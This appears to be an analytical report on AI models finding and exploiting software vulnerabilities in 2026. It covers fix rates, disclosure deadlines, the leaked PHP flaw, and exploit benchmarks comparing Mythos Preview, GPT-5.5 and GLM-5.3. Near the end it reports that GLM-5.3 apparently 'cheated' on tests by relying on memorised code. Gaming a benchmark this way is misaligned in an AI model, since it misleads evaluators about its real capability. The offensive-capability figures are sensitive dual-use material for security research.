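One part rates AI systems on four tasks: finding a vulnerability, proving it is real, writing a patch, and checking a patch. Each rating reflects both how much of the task the system did without human help and how often its results held up. AI agents collected more than 53,000 sources and proposed the ratings, which two of the researchers then reviewed. In a first check, the two agreed with the agents on the level of autonomy in only 10 of 16 cases. They wrote clearer rules, had the agents score everything again, and then agreed on 15 of 16.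 The ratings are careful judgements, but they depend on rules that the researchers settled during the work.

The other part uses public records to measure what has happened, and does not depend on those ratings. It draws on more than 300,000 CVE records published since 2018, lists of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited, Chrome's bug tracker, and the published counts of several disclosure programmes. Its main source for repair times is a sample of 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' discoveries to software vendors and gives the vendors 120 days to respond.

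Among the advisories with a fix, the median time from report to release was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. The most recent quarter was slower, at 148 days, but it covered only six weeks and 28 fixed cases. None of the sampled advisories credited an AI system with the discovery, so the result suggests that the large number of AI findings had not yet slowed vendors' other repairs, but it does not show how quickly vendors fix vulnerabilities found by AI. Chrome's tracker offers some evidence on that question. Its developers fixed reports that credited an AI system in a median of 16 to 26 days, compared with 36 to 45 days for external reports in 2026.

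The share of flaws that got fixed varied far more between programmes than the speed of the fixes. Lbath and colleagues compared programmes that report bugs in different ways. Google's bug-hunting team Project Zero, Google's AI agent Big Sleep and the smaller AI project FuzzingBrain each send a modest number of selected reports. OSS-Fuzz is an automated testing service that open-source projects build into their own routine. Syzbot automatically tests the Linux kernel and sends its findings to the developers in bulk. Patch the Planet is a joint programme of OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits.

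| Programme | Reported | Fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Sleep | 87 | 82 | 94% |
| Project Zero, 2019–2021 | 376 | 351 | 93% |
| OSS-Fuzz, within 90 days | 23,907 | 16,952 | 71% |
| FuzzingBrain | 62 | 36 | 58% |
| Syzbot, within 90 days | 8,387 | 2,168 | 26% |
| Anthropic, firm-reviewed | 1,871 | 464 | 25% |
| Patch the Planet | 2,118 | 506 | 24% |
| Anthropic, sent directly | 3,216 | 165 | 5% |

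Anthropic's share of patched findings is 12.4 per cent, but it would be 25 per cent without the direct reports. The split of its reports differs by nine from the one on its dashboard, a gap too small to matter in practice.

The reports that went through a firm and those sent directly contained different bugs, so the fivefold difference in how often they led to a patch cannot be attributed to the firm's review alone. As of May, the model had rated 175 of the 1,129 direct reports (about 15 per cent) as high or critical, compared with about 76 per cent of those that had gone through a firm. Maintainers fix serious bugs first, and the direct reports also contain more false positives, which never need a patch. The age of the reports does not seem to explain the gap, since a larger share of the direct ones dated from before 22 May.

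Comparisons between programmes are weaker still, because Project Zero's reports had at least a month, and in many cases years, to be fixed before the count, while some of Anthropic's were only days old. Project Zero also reports mostly to companies with paid security teams. Lbath and colleagues warn that the programmes differ in their targets and in the validity, severity and age of their findings, so reporting methods cannot fully explain the difference in fix rates.

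The syzbot figures cover 2019 to 2023, before language models were finding many vulnerabilities, and the share of bugs fixed was about the same as for Anthropic's firm-reviewed reports. Older tools were already sending people more bugs than they could handle, and Mythos Preview has spread that problem to hundreds of projects at once.

### Companies that repair their own code

Companies that use AI to search their own software for flaws have released fixes much faster. Mozilla's surge of Firefox fixes in April is the clearest example. According to Anthropic's May update, the latest release from the security company Palo Alto Networks had more than five times as many patches as usual. Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before, and Microsoft expected its monthly patch count to keep growing for some time.

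Ordinary corporate customers showed the same pattern with a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.7. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, a tool that scans a customer's code and proposes fixes, its users patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities with that model, or about 700 a week. That is thirty times the rate for Anthropic's open-source reports. For OpenAI's competing tool, Codex Security, SecurityWeek reported in June that human reviewers had confirmed more than 70,000 fixes since March. Both totals come from many organisations and may include a lot of minor flaws, so they are weak evidence of how quickly any one company patches.

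Data from the public CVE list is consistent with this. Lbath and colleagues found that vendors and projects issued 2.8 times as many records for their own software between January and October 2026 as they had a year earlier. Records from third parties, such as independent researchers, increased by a factor of only 1.6.

A company can fix bugs in its own software more easily than PaperTray's two volunteers can. It pays the people who write the patches and can order them to drop other work. It doesn't need to contact a stranger, prove that the bug is real or agree on a publication date. It also has its own tests, and the engineer who wrote the faulty code may work nearby. Anthropic gives much the same explanation for how quickly its corporate customers fix bugs.

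Many flaws can remain even after a large number of fixes. Mozilla is unusual because it published both what the model found and what Mozilla fixed. Anthropic's May update did not include a patch count for its partners' findings, so outsiders cannot work out what share the partners had fixed.

Sistany (2026), in *After Cheap Discovery*, thinks this missing share, which he calls release coverage, is the most important number. It is the proportion of known vulnerabilities that a company has fixed by the time it ships a product. He argues that most companies have the data to calculate it but rarely do so when they decide to ship. He also expects the remaining flaws to be worse than average. Teams tend to do the easy repairs first, and the hard ones often involve a basic design mistake that much of the product depends on, which can make the flaws valuable to an attacker. Sistany admits an important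 exception. Bugs in code that reads files from strangers, such as PaperTray's, are often easy to fix and very valuable to attackers. His argument is plausible for large products, but he offers no direct measurements of release coverage to support it.

### Can AI write the patches?

If AI has made flaws easier to find, it might also make them easier to fix. By late 2026 it could do a good part of the repair work. Lbath and colleagues concluded that publicly available systems could patch real software without human help, and that most of the patches worked. By October 2025, Google's CodeMender agent had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects. Linux maintainers accepted all the fixes that another agent, PortGPT, had adapted for older versions of the kernel.

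OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* describes the most ambitious example, a security drive across more than 100 of the company's services. Codex agents wrote every patch, and engineers later had to withdraw only 0.53 per cent of them. This rate is impressive, but it is a limited measure of quality because engineers withdraw a fix when they notice that it has broken something. A patch that breaks nothing but fails to close the hole could stay in place for years. Human patches can fail this way too. Lbath and colleagues cite a study of 4,080 security fixes from before the AI boom, about 7 per cent of which failed to remove the vulnerability completely.

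OpenAI also mobilised more than 250 people for the drive. They corrected the agents' severity ratings, tracked down the teams responsible for the faulty code, and paused assigning work until the agents got better at spotting duplicates, which made up 37 per cent of the findings. People still review changes that could have serious consequences. Follow-up checks showed that some fixes had entered the code but had not reached all of the company's running systems.

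AI agents already work on some fixes in open-source projects. In *Agents on the Patch Path*, Segal, Segal and colleagues (2026) searched the code changes linked to GitHub's reviewed security advisories for signs of AI coding agents, such as a credit in the description of the change. They found signs for 469 advisories, 49 of them about critical flaws. In 21 of the 469 cases, the only evidence was that the project had files set up for an agent, which does not prove that an agent worked on the fix. GitHub took an average of 22 days to review these advisories and 19 days to review others from the same months, a difference that could easily be chance. Because the comparison covers only GitHub's review times, it cannot show whether the agents helped maintainers finish patches sooner.

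Good test scores can also mislead. Research systems now produce a "plausible" patch for more than 80 per cent of the bugs in some collections. Sistany explains that a patch is plausible if the original attack no longer works and the program still passes its existing tests. The bugs in such collections come with a reliable way to trigger them and a good set of tests, so somebody has already done much of the hard work. The password-manager company 1Password reported in August that AI-written patches for complex, new vulnerabilities often contain defects, but Trail of Bits replied that 1Password's benchmark misrepresents AI patching.

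Trail of Bits' Patch the Planet programme is a useful test of whether supplying patches solves the maintainers' problem. *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) announced in June that Trail of Bits' engineers would send fixes as well as bug reports, and that maintainers had already accepted 37 of their changes. By August, according to Trail of Bits, the programme had reported 2,036 potential bugs. Maintainers had accepted fixes for 466 and had yet to accept fixes for another 213, a high acceptance rate of 69 per cent. Ready-made patches clearly help, but the other 1,357 potential bugs, two-thirds of the total, apparently had no fix awaiting review.

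Someone who knows the software still has to judge whether a patch removes the cause of the flaw or only blocks one example of it, consider what else the change might break, adapt it to older versions still in use, and decide when to release it. Sistany argues that most of the cost lies in these tasks and in getting customers to upgrade, so cheaper patch-writing cannot solve the problem on its own. He concedes that he knows of no published breakdown of the costs, and that he would be wrong if writing the patch were the main expense. AI may take over some of these tasks too. Lbath and colleagues found agents that check their own patches, but most of the evidence for how well they do it comes from the agents' developers.

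Anthropic has accepted that repair needs more support. In June, it promised in *Expanding Project Glasswing* to steadily shift its help from finding vulnerabilities to disclosing them, fixing them and getting the patches installed. In August, it committed $35 million in credits to open-source security, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026). The credits pay for the use of AI models, which can help a volunteer draft a patch, but they don't pay for the volunteer's time checking it. Lbath and colleagues recommend that funders spend more on review, patches and fixes for older versions than on finding more vulnerabilities.

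Patching had not sped up by November. Garrity recorded 421 patched findings on Anthropic's dashboard after its late-August update, which works out to about 24 patches a week since May. From late August to 2 November, the rate was about 21 a week.

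## Why keep the flaws secret, and how fast must a fix be installed?

Amodei said Anthropic was keeping most of the flaws private because "the bad guys will exploit" any it disclosed before developers had fixed them, according to Formosa Deportiva. Many vulnerabilities never get an exploit, so his prediction is too strong if applied to every flaw, but attackers could do a lot of damage with only a few of the thousands still unpatched. The weak point in his argument is that attackers might find the same flaws on their own.

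### The assumption behind the deadlines

Anthropic's 90-day limit gives maintainers time to write a patch and some reason to hurry. Once a patch is out, Anthropic waits about 45 days before publishing the details, so that users have time to install it. If the two PaperTray volunteers released their patch after 30 days, Anthropic would publish the details around day 75, and the bank and the school district would have had about six weeks to update.

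Both limits rest on the assumption that nobody else will find the flaw in the meantime. Lbath and colleagues trace this assumption to a time when discoveries were rare. If an expert needed weeks to find the mistake in PaperTray, a second expert was unlikely to find the same one around the same time. Security researchers call a second, independent find a rediscovery. Once an attacker has rediscovered a flaw, secrecy mainly keeps users from learning about it.

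The standard estimate dates from 2017, when Ablon and Bogart of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, put the share of privately held zero-days that others find at about 5.7 per cent a year. If the risk is spread evenly over the year, the chance for a flaw kept secret for 90 days is:

1 − (1 − 0.057)^(90/365) ≈ 0.014

A risk of 1.4 per cent is easy to accept for one flaw, but in November 4,458 findings that Anthropic had reported were still unpatched. At the 2017 rate, other people would find about 64 of them in 90 days. At a yearly rate of 50 per cent, a figure chosen only for illustration, they would find about 700.

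The true rate is probably well above 5.7 per cent by now. Two people who give the same model the same code are likely to find some of the same flaws, and many more people are looking for them. Lbath and colleagues counted 10,326 different finders credited in CVE records between January and October 2026, compared with 3,987 a year earlier.

### The PHP flaws

The best-known recent case of rediscovery involves PHP, the language behind about 70 per cent of websites. The Californian security firm Calif began auditing PHP with OpenAI's tools in late July 2026, at the PHP Foundation's request. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* reports that a Calif researcher found a critical vulnerability on 11 August and that OpenAI's researchers found it the same day. Wiz, a security firm owned by Google, found it on 19 August and reported it five days later, according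 to OKDiario's *Escondidos más de una década en el lenguaje*.

Lbath and colleagues count three parties that reported the same flaw within six weeks. They date the case to October, when it became public, but Calif and Wiz sent their reports in August.

The three finds were less independent than they sound. Calif and OpenAI were working in the same programme, and Wiz used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as well as a Google model. The PHP Foundation had also known about the underlying weakness since 2024 but had found no way to exploit or fix it. But attackers can share a starting point too. Calif's researcher said he had used no special models and no tools that others couldn't get.

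Amazon recorded attempts to exploit the flaws four days before the patch was due, according to TechRadar's *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug*. Mint's *Decade-old PHP bug puts websites at risk* reported that Amazon could not tell how the attackers had learned of the flaws. It may have been through a leak or another rediscovery.

On 20 October the flaws' CVE numbers began to spread on forums and social media. One person who posted them, a self-employed consultant, later apologised and said his contact had told him there was no embargo (an agreement to stay silent until a set time). Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic* notes that others had leaked the news too. That evening Calif accidentally published a video of a working attack.

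The PHP project brought its release forward by a day, to 14:00 UTC on 21 October. But Chainguard, a security company that had received the patch in advance, published software containing it more than six hours before that time. The PHP Foundation accused Chainguard of disregarding weeks of coordination, according to Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026). Chainguard's chief executive defended the decision, saying he had first consulted other researchers and had released the fix to everyone, not just to customers.

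From Calif's report to the patch took 71 days, comfortably within the usual 90, and the embargo still failed.

### Should the secrecy be shorter?

On 6 May, the day after Amodei spoke in New York, Linus Torvalds proposed nearly the opposite policy for Linux, the operating system kernel he created. Peisach's *Documentation* (2026), a reply on the kernel developers' mailing list, quotes him suggesting a rule that "a 'security' bug that is found by AI is public". The Linux 7.1 documentation adopted much the same position, that developers should treat AI-assisted reports as public because such findings "systematically surface simultaneously across multiple researchers" (quoted in Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security Bug, Responsible AI Use*).

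The rule extends an older one in the Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs*, which already made an exception to private reporting for bugs that are trivial to discover, such as those found by a widely available scanning tool. For bugs that stay private, the kernel team will delay a finished fix by at most seven days, or 14 in exceptional cases, and only to allow for testing and large coordinated rollouts. These limits run from the start of the release process, whereas the 90 days run from discovery.

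There is a good case for publishing sooner. If attackers can find a flaw with the same model, secrecy gives them an advantage over users, who could otherwise switch off the affected feature or disconnect the system. Public reports also let more people help with the repair and spare maintainers some duplicate reports. Embargoes get harder to keep as more companies join them. At least ten organisations worked with Wiz and the PHP developers on the response, and any of them could have leaked the secret.

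The main argument against a time limit on secrecy is that a flaw may take longer to fix than the limit allows. PHP's developers, for example, had to make major changes to the language's engine. Under the 30-day limit that Anthropic plans for 2027, even with the extension, the details would have come out on 24 September, nearly four weeks before anyone had a patch to install.

Two companies that protect websites defended embargoes after the PHP leak. Akamai's *TLP Is Not a Suggestion* argues that secrecy gives security firms time to have protections ready when the patch arrives, and that an insider who publishes early to get attention leaves everyone outside the group exposed for hours. Akamai also concedes that the system has no legal force and works only because the participants want it to. Both companies benefit from the advance notice embargoes give them, but Akamai's point about exposure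 is sound.

Which side is right depends largely on how hard the flaw is to find. Keeping a flaw secret for 90 days protects very little if any public model can find it in an afternoon, but if only a restricted model can find it, publication tells attackers about a flaw they could not have found themselves. Amodei's reason was strong in May, when few people had Mythos Preview, but it gets weaker as comparable models spread. Anthropic's shorter deadlines for 2027 fit that reasoning.

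### Why a patch gives the flaw away

Releasing a patch starts a second race, between attackers and the people who have to install it. The PaperTray volunteers' new version differs from the old one at the faulty line, so anyone who compares the two can see what changed and try to work out why. The hospital that updates that night is safe from this flaw, but the bank and the school district are easier to attack than before until they install the patch too.

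Dimon described this race to the New York audience, according to Fortune. He said people used to have "a week or two" to install a patch, and added, "Now you say it's got to be like minutes."

Attackers used to need time because working backwards from a patch took rare skills. The WannaCry ransomware struck in 2017, 59 days after Microsoft released the patch that would have stopped it. A 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant covered 25 N-days, which are vulnerabilities that are already public but still unpatched on many machines. Sixteen of them took a month or more to exploit. Both examples come from *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published in June.

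The study measured how much AI shortens the work of turning a patch into an exploit. Without human help, Mythos Preview produced eight working exploits from 18 Firefox patches and eight from 21 Windows patches. The first Firefox exploit took just under an hour and the full set about 12 hours. The Windows exploits cost about $2,000 each in model use. Even with their safeguards off, the best of Anthropic's public models produced only two Firefox exploits, and none succeeded on Windows.

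These results support "hours" better than Dimon's "minutes", and more than half of the patches yielded no exploit. The Firefox tests also covered only one component, so an attacker would still have had to escape the browser's sandbox. A real attack involves further work, such as finding targets and avoiding detection, and Lbath and colleagues found that the time between disclosure and recorded attacks has not clearly shortened so far. Still, organisations can no longer count on having a safe fortnight in which to install updates.

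Firefox users faced a further delay because Mozilla's fixes appear in its public source code before they ship in a new release. For the patches in the study, the median wait was 19 days, during which attackers could study a fix that users could not yet install. Mozilla has since moved its small updates from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule.

The study also casts doubt on Anthropic's 45-day wait between a patch and the technical write-up. Attackers with a capable model, or the skill to work without one, can start from the patch itself. The wait still slows down attackers who have neither.

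### How long organisations take to install fixes

Most organisations take much longer than hours to install a fix. Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches found that organisations had fully dealt with only 26 per cent of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025, down from 38 per cent the year before. These vulnerabilities are listed in a US government catalogue of flaws that attackers have already used, so organisations should have dealt with them first. Sistany adds that the median time to deal with one fully rose from 32 days to 43, and that the share left entirely untouched rose from 12 to 16 per cent.

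The decline seems to come from a growing number of cases rather than slower work. Qualys, a security company that contributed to Verizon's report, found that teams still closed cases in a median of nine days. But the number of cases, each a known exploited flaw on a particular system, had grown by 78 per cent, to 527 million, and teams reached a smaller share of them. Installation, like repair, involves more work than people can handle. All of this happened before Mythos Preview existed. In the first ten months of 2026, the number of new CVE records was more than double that of a year earlier.

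Some machines have no patch to install. Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding* reported that nearly 73 per cent of PHP installations were running versions past the end of official support. Some Linux distributors adapt fixes for older versions, but many owners needed a major upgrade, which can break a website. Customers of shared hosting services had to wait for their provider. ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reported that even after updating, many teams struggled to confirm they were safe, because the version numbers their servers displayed were unreliable.

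Hospitals have as much reason as banks to test a patch before installing it, since a faulty one can disable equipment that a patient needs. In one study that Lbath and colleagues cite, about 3 per cent of automated security updates to software components stopped the program from building properly. An organisation that installed 100 such updates a month without testing would expect about three to fail this way, plus any that caused subtler faults. Medical devices and industrial control systems are even harder to patch, since many can be updated only during fixed maintenance periods or only by the manufacturer.

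Testing is as useful as before, but each day spent on it now carries more risk. That is a reason to shorten tests, especially on systems exposed to the internet, but not to skip them, because an untested update could harm a hospital as much as an attack could. Automatic updates help less than one might expect. Lbath and colleagues cite a study of 8.4 million vulnerable machines in which silent updates took 27 days to reach half of the machines and manual updates took 41. Microsoft's managed update service for Windows typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90 per cent of an organisation's devices, and forces a restart only on day 11.

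### Protections that work without a patch

Attackers tried to exploit the PHP flaws millions of times, but there were few confirmed break-ins. TechRadar attributes this largely to address space layout randomisation, which changes where a program's code sits in memory so attackers cannot predict its location. This kind of defence can work even against undiscovered flaws. A consultant quoted by ITPro said the confirmed break-ins mainly involved Palo Alto firewalls whose administration pages were open to the internet. Closing those pages to outsiders would have blocked that route without a patch.

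Filters can also stop malicious traffic before it reaches a vulnerable machine. Cloudflare switched on protection against the PHP flaws about nine hours before they became public, according to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*, and saw thousands of attempts to exploit them in the ten hours before the announcement. Its competitor Fastly criticised an unnamed vendor for deploying a filter early. Fastly's *CVEs and Good Corporate Citizenship* points out that attackers can test which requests a filter blocks and work out what it is meant to stop, which endangers everyone without one. This danger is real, but the attempts Amazon had already recorded make the early filter easier to defend. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised those who could not patch to take the system offline. Parts of Wikipedia and the Metropolitan Police's website went offline as a precaution.

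In its May update, Anthropic recommended older measures that help even if a patch arrives late, including safer default settings, a second proof of identity at login, and detailed logs that help staff notice intruders. All are sensible, but the evidence for such measures is uneven. Lbath and colleagues graded 15 proposed protections and found moderate evidence for removing unneeded features and for dividing software into compartments, so that a break-in to one part does not expose the rest. After Chrome began separating websites from each other in this way, reports of bugs that let one site reach another's data fell from nine to two in six months.

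They rated the evidence weak for limiting what each user and program may do, for detecting intruders, and for isolating systems that cannot receive updates. Nobody had tested any of the 15 measures against attackers using AI. A weak rating means researchers have little data on a measure, which may still work well. Isolation from the rest of the network may be the only practical choice for an old hospital scanner whose manufacturer no longer issues patches.

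## Did other models catch up within the window?

By the end of August 2026, less than four months after Amodei's speech, a Chinese model that anyone can download had come close to Mythos Preview at building exploits. Whether the six-to-twelve-month forecast was too long depends on what "catch up" means.

Catching up can mean closing the gap between the best Chinese model and the best American model of the same day. Both keep improving, so a Chinese model can stay four months behind for years. It can also mean reaching a fixed level once, such as the skill Mythos Preview had in spring 2026. A rival can reach that level without helping attackers if access to its model is restricted. A hospital with unpatched software therefore cares most about free use, when criminals and hostile states can use that level of skill without anyone being able to refuse them, watch them or cut them off.

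### How far ahead Mythos Preview was

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview in April on two kinds of task. One was capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

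The institute's cyber ranges are simulated networks in which a model must carry out a long attack from start to finish. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The range has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-protected network.

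In May, the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and a second range in three of ten. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the newer version also did better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Both models had improved faster than the institute expected. According to The Decoder, the institute had already shortened its estimate of the doubling time for AI's cyber capabilities from eight months to 4.7, and both models substantially exceeded even the faster rate.

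The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, used ExploitBench to measure how well models build exploits. The benchmark contains 41 known vulnerabilities in the part of Chrome that runs websites' code, and counts how many of 16 milestones towards a complete exploit a model reaches for each one. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview reached 57.2 per cent of the milestones, GPT-5.5 40.7 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 38.1 per cent. On CAISI's capture-the-flag test, GPT-5.5 scored 70.5 per cent and Mythos Preview 65.6 per cent, but a gap of that size could be due to chance.

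The difference was much larger for complete exploits. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview built a complete exploit for 21 of the 41 vulnerabilities in ExploitBench, while no other model built any in the standard set-up. Anthropic's researchers ran Mythos Preview on ExploitBench themselves, and the academics who built the test verified the results. On ExploitGym, which has 898 vulnerabilities, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 within two hours and Opus 4.6 on 15.

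The security writer Schneier disputed the general view that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, writing in June that this was "just not true". He gave no test results. His claim doesn't contradict the scores above, because he was writing about finding flaws, while ExploitBench and ExploitGym measure how well a model exploits flaws it has been given.

*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, treats the two skills separately. It combines about fifteen cyber tests, most of them about building exploits, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. According to Epoch, some people had seen no difference between the two models because they used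 results from an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, or from tests that were too easy to separate them.

Epoch was less sure about finding flaws. Serious vulnerabilities published by 21 large organisations were 142 per cent above the 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic's partners had just received their free usage, and the same spending on older models might have found many of the same flaws. The security start-up AISLE claimed that some small open models could recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had presented. Epoch concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview probably improved on them by raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better.

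Schneier was therefore probably close to right about finding flaws, though he was more certain than the evidence allowed. Lbath and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from different evidence. They found that by October 2025 AI agents could discover and validate real vulnerabilities without human help, and that open-weight models reached comparable autonomy within months. Attackers who only wanted to find flaws could therefore do so before the window closed. Mythos Preview's clear lead was in turning flaws into exploits, so that skill is the better test of whether other models caught up.

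### The American rivals

Amodei had guessed that other American labs were one to three months behind, and OpenAI caught up within that time. On 23 June, seven weeks after his speech, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber outperformed Claude Mythos 5 on key benchmarks. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 two weeks earlier, and it was modestly better at cyber tasks than its predecessor, Mythos Preview. By mid-August, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was within two percentage points of Mythos 5 on ExploitBench.

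If "catch up" means that any rival reaches the level of Mythos Preview, it took less than two months. Attackers still could not use the rival model freely, because OpenAI, like Anthropic, required organisations to register before using its most capable models for exploit work. But keeping this capability from attackers no longer depended on Anthropic alone.

### The Chinese lag before August

Z.ai, a Beijing company also known as Zhipu AI, released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 16 June. CAISI judged its cyber skill similar to that of Opus 4.6, released in February. Testers usually measure a lag this way, by finding an older leading model with about the same scores and counting the months between the two releases.

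AISI used the same method in July and found that GLM-5.2 lagged by four months on short tasks, where it was level with Opus 4.6, and by almost seven months on the cyber ranges, where it got only as far as Opus 4.5. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares these lags with the six to ten months that the institute had measured through most of 2025. On tasks that both models always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17.

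GLM-5.2 was four months behind Opus 4.6, but its gap to Mythos Preview was larger. It scored 21.4 per cent on ExploitBench, compared with Mythos Preview's 57.2 per cent. In *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the AI security firm Irregular reported that the model solved none of the firm's simulated multi-stage attacks, though it often completed the first stages. AISI warned that it could not predict from its figures whether open-weight models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made.

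Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, the next leading Chinese model, on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model reached 32 per cent of the milestones on ExploitBench but completed none of the 41 exploits, while the best American models completed 20 on average. However, it finished The Last Ones in one of ten attempts and completed 17 steps on average, well above GLM-5.2's 11.

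In late July, Amodei's window of six to twelve months still looked reasonable, and some people thought it was too short. Pukar Hamal, the head of SecurityPal AI, told Axios in June that China lacked the advanced chips and the data to build a competitive frontier model.

### How close GLM-5.3 came

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, two months after GLM-5.2, and published the weights about two weeks later. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes how the company gave GLM-5.2 more practice in simulated workspaces, some of which rewarded it for finding security flaws. The model's score on ExploitBench more than doubled, which Z.ai had not set out to achieve. This weakens Hamal's argument, since extra practice for an existing model takes far less computing power than training a new one from scratch.

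The table compares GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview and with Mythos 5, using the tests for which comparable figures exist.

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, share of milestones | 54.4% | 57.2% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym, exploits in two hours | 105 | 157 | – |
| ExploitGym, exploits in six hours | 130 | – | 247 |
| Anthropic's exploit test, successes in 410 attempts | 50 | 56 | – |
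| Irregular's multi-stage attacks, share of runs completed | 23% at most | 29.2% | 36.7% |

GLM-5.3 appears to nearly match Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, but CAISI tested Mythos Preview, while Z.ai supplied the scores for GLM-5.3 and Mythos 5. Z.ai's score for GLM-5.3, its own new model, is probably sound, because its scores for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 are almost identical to those from the British and American institutes.

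GLM-5.3 managed two-thirds as many exploits as Mythos Preview on ExploitGym. My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* notes that Z.ai adjusted its time limits for each model's speed, which makes this comparison looser. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports a six-hour comparison with Mythos 5 that shows a wider gap.

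The main evidence that GLM-5.3 caught up comes from Anthropic, which made the most direct comparison with Mythos Preview. In *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*, Ahmed (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts (about 12 per cent) and Mythos Preview in 56 (about 14 per cent). On a second test, GLM-5.3 scored 4 per cent, Mythos Preview 6 per cent and Kimi K3 zero.

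The difference between 50 and 56 could easily be due to chance. If the attempts were independent, the true gap could be from about three percentage points in favour of GLM-5.3 to six in favour of Mythos Preview. A six-point gap would be large when success rates are this low, so the test shows that the models were close but not that they were equal.

GLM-5.3 probably had not caught up with Mythos Preview at carrying out a whole attack. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attacks at least once each, the best result the firm had recorded for an open-weight model. Even if it had completed those three on every attempt, it would have succeeded in only 23 per cent of its runs, compared with 29.2 per cent for Mythos Preview in the figures Epoch collected. Irregular may have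 changed its set of attacks between the two tests, so the comparison may not be exact.

Z.ai's best-known result, GLM-5.3's score on the CyberGym test, is its least informative. CyberGym measures whether a model can trigger a crash when given a description of a known flaw, which is much easier than finding the flaw. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent, narrowly ahead of Mythos 5 at 83.8, and some reports took this to mean that it was better at detecting vulnerabilities. Epoch had already described the test as essentially saturated.

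Models' memory of public code may also inflate their scores on tests of finding vulnerabilities. Irregular planted vulnerabilities in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to locate them. In roughly 80 per cent of the successful runs it examined, the model had drawn on its memory of the original code, which it could use to notice or confirm what had changed. Memory would help less with code the model had never seen. Irregular had seen the same behaviour in closed models, so this does not show that GLM-5.3's scores are more inflated than those of its American rivals.

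Commercial interests also complicate the evidence. Z.ai benefits if people think GLM-5.3 is powerful. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with Z.ai and restrict their own strongest models, so they benefit if people think an unrestricted rival is dangerous. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, warned three days after the announcement that open models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". CAISI, which does not sell models, put GLM-5.3 around four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. That is close to Anthropic's estimate. Four months before mid-August is mid-April, just after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

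GLM-5.3 reached the level of Mythos Preview, but American models had improved in the meantime, and it did not match the newest one. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten attacks in a separate test by Irregular, though the attacks were not identical to those GLM-5.3 faced.

### When attackers could use such a model freely

Anthropic itself released a model with comparable skill, Claude Fable 5, to the public in June. In Z.ai's August tests, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were the only models that beat GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. Anthropic had added safeguards meant to stop customers from using Fable 5 for cyberattacks. In a document covering both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it judged them extremely difficult, though not impossible, to break.

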